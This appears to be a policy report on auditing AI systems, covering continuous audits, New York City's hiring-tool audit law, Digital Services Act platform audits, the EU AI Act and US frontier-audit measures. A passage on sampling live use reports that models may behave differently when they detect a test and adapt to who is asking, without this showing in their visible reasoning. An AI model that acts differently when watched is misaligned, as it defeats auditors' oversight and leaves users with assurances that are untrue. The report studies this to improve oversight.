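The automated part of a continuous audit is cheap, because the hourly check costs almost nothing and the betting test needs only records that the vendor already has. Skilled people to investigate the alarms and interview staff cost much more. A frontier developer can afford the millions of dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the highest assurance levels, but a small hiring vendor cannot. A yearly audit with automated checks in between would be more realistic for the vendor.

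A permanent audit could also become surveillance of the system's users, depending on what data the auditor needs. The betting test requires each applicant's sex and the tool's decision, but no names or CVs. Checking how a chatbot treats people in crisis is more intrusive because someone has to read conversations, and doing this continuously would expose far more people than a single study. To limit the exposure, the auditor could take a small random sample and delete it after a fixed period.

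Frequent publication would also weaken differential privacy. Publishing weekly counts of users in crisis, each with an ε of 0.5, could bring the total ε for someone who used the chatbot all year to 26, which offers hardly any protection. Job applicants are less exposed, since most appear in the data only once.

Critics of embedded evaluators warn that auditors who stay for years may grow close to the company. A continuous audit can reduce this risk by relying on rules that the auditor set at the start. Under these rules, a finding goes under review when the stake reaches 20 or the model's fingerprint changes, however close the auditor has become to the engineers. That closeness could still influence the investigation that follows, so someone from another team should do it, at least for serious alarms.

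Minkkinen and colleagues argue that if people can't be expected to trust an opaque AI system, they have little reason to trust an opaque automated auditor, and that a second automated auditor to check the first would have the same problem. They propose keeping the auditing software simple and transparent. The betting test meets that standard because anyone with the records can recalculate the stake. An auditor can also test the alarm by secretly adding invented decisions that favour men to a copy of the data and checking whether the alarm goes off.

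### The limits of sampling live use

Sampling live use is attractive because models may behave differently when they detect a test. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors should "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced that people should review random conversations. He said, "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

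Steinhardt is right about this, and random samples are also poor at finding rare problems that already exist. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 100,000, reviewers who read 10,000 random conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing a case, and they would need to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance. No sample of today's conversations can show what a model will do when the developer connects it to a new tool next month.

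But Chiodo's argument is about whether a system behaves in ordinary use as it did in the audit. Transluce's finding that models adapt to the person asking makes that question more urgent, and Steinhardt says this adaptation no longer shows in newer models' visible reasoning. An auditor who relies only on tests could therefore keep renewing an audit finding that was never true for ordinary users.

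Auditors need red teams to test a new tool before its release and search for failures that no user has encountered yet. When a red team finds one, the auditor can add a test for it to the automated checks and look for it in the next sample of conversations.

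## What legally required audits have delivered

A company may never fix a fault, even after a red team finds it and an auditor adds it to next month's checks. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that audits produce information for others to act on but don't ensure accountability. A law can make action more likely in four ways. It can require audits, so that companies with something to hide can't skip them. It can set a standard, so that results mean the same thing across companies. It can require publication of the results, and it can attach consequences to a bad result or a missing audit.

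### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, took effect in July 2023. Employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the audit on their websites and tell candidates that they use the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

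The law requires an audit and publication of the results, but sets hardly any standards. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.73, or even 0.30, could publish the figure and keep using the tool under this law, though other laws against discrimination still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The penalties, $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, are for failing to audit, publish or notify.

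The duty also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* and conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

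### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices to candidates published under the law. Wright and colleagues assigned each student several employers and allowed up to 30 minutes per employer, about as long as a determined job seeker might spend. Across 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

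These figures don't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit might not have used such a tool, might have decided its tool was exempt, or might still have been looking for an auditor. Outsiders can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because researchers can count employers that comply but not those that don't. The sample was also limited to employers that recruit Cornell graduates or offer well-known internships. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants.

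When the researchers asked employers to correct any errors, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Another published an audit with a long disclaimer explaining why it believed it had not needed an audit.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit with low impact ratios would help the plaintiffs. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below that threshold, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This is what we would expect if employers published mainly good results, but it doesn't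 prove that they did.

### What was in the reports

More audit reports were available by November 2024. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 44 of them, containing 116 audits by 11 auditors. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The six researchers' institutions include three universities, and two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination in hiring.

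In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier figure less than it seems to, because each audit reports many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to be counted. It does show that some employers published unflattering numbers.

Data quality was a bigger problem. The rules let auditors use invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. One audit generated the applicants' scores at random, which almost guarantees roughly equal results for every group and reveals nothing about the tool. The rules also let auditors pool data from many employers that use the same software, so an employer could publish an audit that included none of its own applicants, and readers often couldn't tell.

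Most audits also lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.90 between their selection rates, but another 300 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected every one, it selected 270 of 1,300 women, and the ratio falls to 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

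Some of the researchers' ten recommendations would cost very little. Employers could send every audit to the city in a standard format for a public archive, and keep old versions online. At the time, some employers and auditors were replacing the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year.

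### The city's enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. In December 2025 New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the main findings. Of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

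The 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell and the ACLU, so all of them had published something. Neither review could detect employers that had ignored the law altogether.

The low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply, because rejected applicants rarely know that software made the decision, let alone how much weight the employer gave it. The department nevertheless told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and cited limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations, including better complaint handling and closer reviews of audits. It declined to look into why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting,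 which sells these audits, so they would gain from stricter enforcement.

Stronger enforcement may now be coming. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has a larger budget, a new analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Algorithmic decisions are among the department's early priorities. If Levine's staff demanded records from employers that have published no audit results, the city would learn how many of them use automated employment decision tools.

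So far the law has created a small market for auditors and a public record. Nobody has shown that the law has reduced discrimination, and the audits are too few and the data too patchy to show it.

### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The DSA, which also gives researchers a right to data, imposes much heavier duties on the largest online platforms and search engines. Each must assess its own systemic risks at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, and must then reduce them. Every year an outside auditor checks whether the company has met these and its other obligations under the Act.

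The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor can't have sold it related services in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. In the last two cases, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt a plan for making them or explain why it won't. The company must publish the report within three months of receiving it, but can remove confidential information.

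As written, this law includes the provisions that New York's law lacks. The European Commission can fine a company for breaking the underlying rules as well as for failing to commission an audit.

The first reports appeared in November 2024, mostly from large accounting and consulting firms. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, a specialist that also produced about a fifth of the New York reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Several platforms received negative conclusions on particular duties, so the auditors did not approve everything their clients did.

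The audits were weaker on the questions that matter most to the public. Daniel Holznagel, a German judge who studies platform law, argued in 2025 that auditors had let platforms define the benchmarks for their own audits. This was understandable, because the DSA requires measures to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" without specifying how to assess them. But a platform that defines "effective" has much the same advantage as a hiring vendor that chooses its own fairness metric. Holznagel also criticised auditors for declining to judge compliance with duties that the Commission was already investigating. Declining avoids contradicting the regulator, but it leaves the most disputed conduct without an independent opinion.

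A civil society coalition coordinated by CDT Europe found that the first risk assessment reports concentrated on harmful content posted by users and covered risks from the platforms' own design, such as recommendation systems that keep people scrolling, much less. The reports described many safeguards but gave little data on whether they worked.

The duty to assess risks has changed at least one product. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain without first submitting a risk assessment. Within weeks the Commission opened proceedings over the danger of addiction, especially for children. TikTok suspended the rewards almost immediately and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The Commission brought about this change by enforcing the duty, without waiting for the yearly audit.

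The Commission opened the case that led to its fine on X before the first audit reports existed, so that case did not start with an audit either. The audits may still have supplied evidence or prompted less public corrections, but their public record contains no clear case of an auditor discovering a serious breach that then led to a penalty.

The second round of reports came out in November 2025, and the first group of platforms had until about the end of November 2026 to publish the third. By then, auditors could compare a platform's promises with two years of results, which should make it harder for platforms to repeat vague assurances. ChatGPT will join the audited platforms in January 2027, starting with a risk assessment. Its first audit should follow within a year.

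### Self-checks and outside checks in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before anyone sells a high-risk AI system, but the company that built the system often does the assessment itself.

| System | Who checks it before sale | Date agreed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces | The provider, if it fully applies official EU standards or specifications; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
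| AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices | An outside body, under the law for that product | 2 August 2028 |

The outside checkers are "notified bodies", which national authorities approve and supervise. The original dates were August 2026 for the first two groups and August 2027 for the third. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards were late. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the new dates in May 2026.

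The hiring vendor would therefore check its own tool. It would have to meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, sign a declaration that it had done so, and add an entry to a public database. Authorities could demand its documentation, but a rejected applicant could not read the test results. Authorities could also fine the vendor up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

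New York requires an outside auditor and published numbers but sets no standard for the numbers to meet. For the same product, the EU sets fairly detailed requirements but lets the vendor decide whether its system meets them. Combining the EU's requirements with New York's outside auditor and publication rule would protect applicants more than either law does alone.

The Act has separate rules for the largest general-purpose models. Their developers have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories promise to use independent outside evaluators. Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find qualified evaluators.

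### The United States in late 2026

American law on frontier audits is newer and patchier. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes three such state laws passed in 2026. The coalition campaigns for these laws and contributed to some of them.

| Measure | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers must have a yearly independent audit | Law |
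| California SB 813 | A state agency must convene working groups to set standards for independent verifiers | Law |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone offering or conducting an AI audit must register with the state | Law |
| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission must recommend a system for licensing auditors | Law |
| FRONTIER Act | The largest AI companies would have to submit their models to independent audits | Federal bill |
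| White House accord | Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors | Voluntary |

Of the six measures, only the Illinois law requires a developer to undergo an audit. The California laws bind a state agency and the auditors, and Virginia's binds a commission, whose recommendations legislators should consider in early 2027.

SB 315 also requires developers to publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, update it every year, and report on new models before deploying them. It has rules on what auditors can see, how long developers keep records and what they publish. If auditors mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework, the developer will still write much of the standard. California's working groups might produce a better standard, but Illinois doesn't have to adopt it.

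California passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI, in 2025. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, while government bodies verify their claims. The report says SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York State and Illinois, but that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

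The FRONTIER Act has support from both parties in Congress. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed the bill's audit requirement, the first time the company had supported a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI supports only parts of the bill. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

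### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 contains commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed to a timetable with the administration's AI task force, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor, and announces a plan and timeline for technical safety controls.
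- By 31 January 2027, each has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the other deadlines also allows a company to hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to apply, so the company could negotiate the scope of the audit while still drafting the criteria.

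Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't say who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, and one could hire the firm that helped design its controls. The criticism is right, although Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation.

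The pledges are voluntary, though breaking them might carry some legal risk. The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers, and a public promise to undergo an audit could become evidence in such a case. That is still much weaker than a law that makes it an offence not to hire an auditor. The accord's main advantage is speed, because six large developers should have auditors before most legislatures could require them.

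### Is it too early to require audits?

Opponents of mandates argue that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier model well. CDT supports outside assessment but concedes there is little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise. Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If a legislature writes a specific test into law, companies may still be passing it years after it stops measuring anything useful.

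The history of financial auditing offers mixed evidence on this point. The United States began requiring audited accounts from companies that sold shares to the public in 1933 and 1934, and this requirement helped to create general auditing standards, which the profession adopted in the late 1940s. In the meantime, however, auditors approved the accounts of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company that had invented about $19 million of its assets, including inventory in warehouses that did not exist. Auditors did not routinely visit clients' warehouses until after the fraud came to light in 1938.

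A mandate can allow for changes in audit methods by specifying what an auditor may see and must report, while letting a regulator update the tests. Lawmakers should not promise the public that an audited model is safe until the methods can support that claim. The arithmetic for auditing hiring tools is already well understood, so New York could have set a minimum impact ratio from the start, or required employers to justify a lower one.

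### Too few auditors

Mandates could also create more demand than competent auditors can meet. Only 11 firms produced the New York audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, and far fewer organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Six developers that need auditors by the same 31 December deadline will have to compete for them or hire less experienced firms.

Supporters of legally required audits argue that qualified auditors will not appear until someone has to pay for them. New York's law drew firms into the business, but several interviewees in the study by Groves and colleagues disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. Demand alone therefore does not ensure that auditors are good. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines the case for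 making it a profession.

Governments could also build capacity directly. The European think tank interface wants the EU to support a market for outside assessment through grants and competitions, and to consider expanding public evaluation bodies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit evaluators and fund their work, so that developers no longer select the people who test their safety claims. Either approach would take years, which is a reason to phase in an audit mandate, starting with the largest developers, rather than wait until there are enough auditors to pass one.

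### Box-ticking and cost

The best example for people who think mandated audits become paperwork is New York, where an employer can publish a table of ratios based on other companies' applicants, change nothing and describe its software as audited. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen of CDT, who once led responsible AI work at Meta, argues that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe and wants audits that can change what companies do.

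A useless audit can also do harm if it protects the developer from legal claims. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given developers certified by private verifiers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. A person harmed by a certified model might then have been worse off than if nobody had audited it. The version that passed focuses on standards for the verifiers.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could ignore the most consequential ways in which risks arise, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. CDT sets out eight conditions for effective assessment, but a legislator could start by testing a bill against these three warnings. New York's law does badly on the first because it covers selection rates but not how the employer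 uses the tool. CDT thinks the law was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. SB 315 covers catastrophic risks but would not help someone rejected by a biased hiring tool.

A better design can keep a failing audit mandate from being a box-ticking exercise, as it did for Gujarat's pollution audits. But New York could copy Gujarat's back-checks and random assignment of auditors and still achieve little if nobody investigated employers that published no audit.

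Cost is a more serious objection for small companies than for large ones. Desai warns that if smaller firms can't afford the assurance process, there will be gaps in the market. High costs could also help the largest developers, which can spread them over far more customers. The DSA and SB 315 avoid much of this problem by covering only very large platforms and frontier developers. New York's law doesn't exempt small employers, but it lets them share a vendor's pooled audit, which is cheap and reveals little about each employer.

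It would be fairer to split the work of auditing hiring software between vendors and employers. The vendor, which has the code and most of the data, could pay for a full audit once a year. Each employer could add its own selection rates, which take an afternoon to calculate if it has kept the records. New York City could not easily require this, because many vendors are based outside the city and beyond its authority. A state or national legislature would have authority over more of them.
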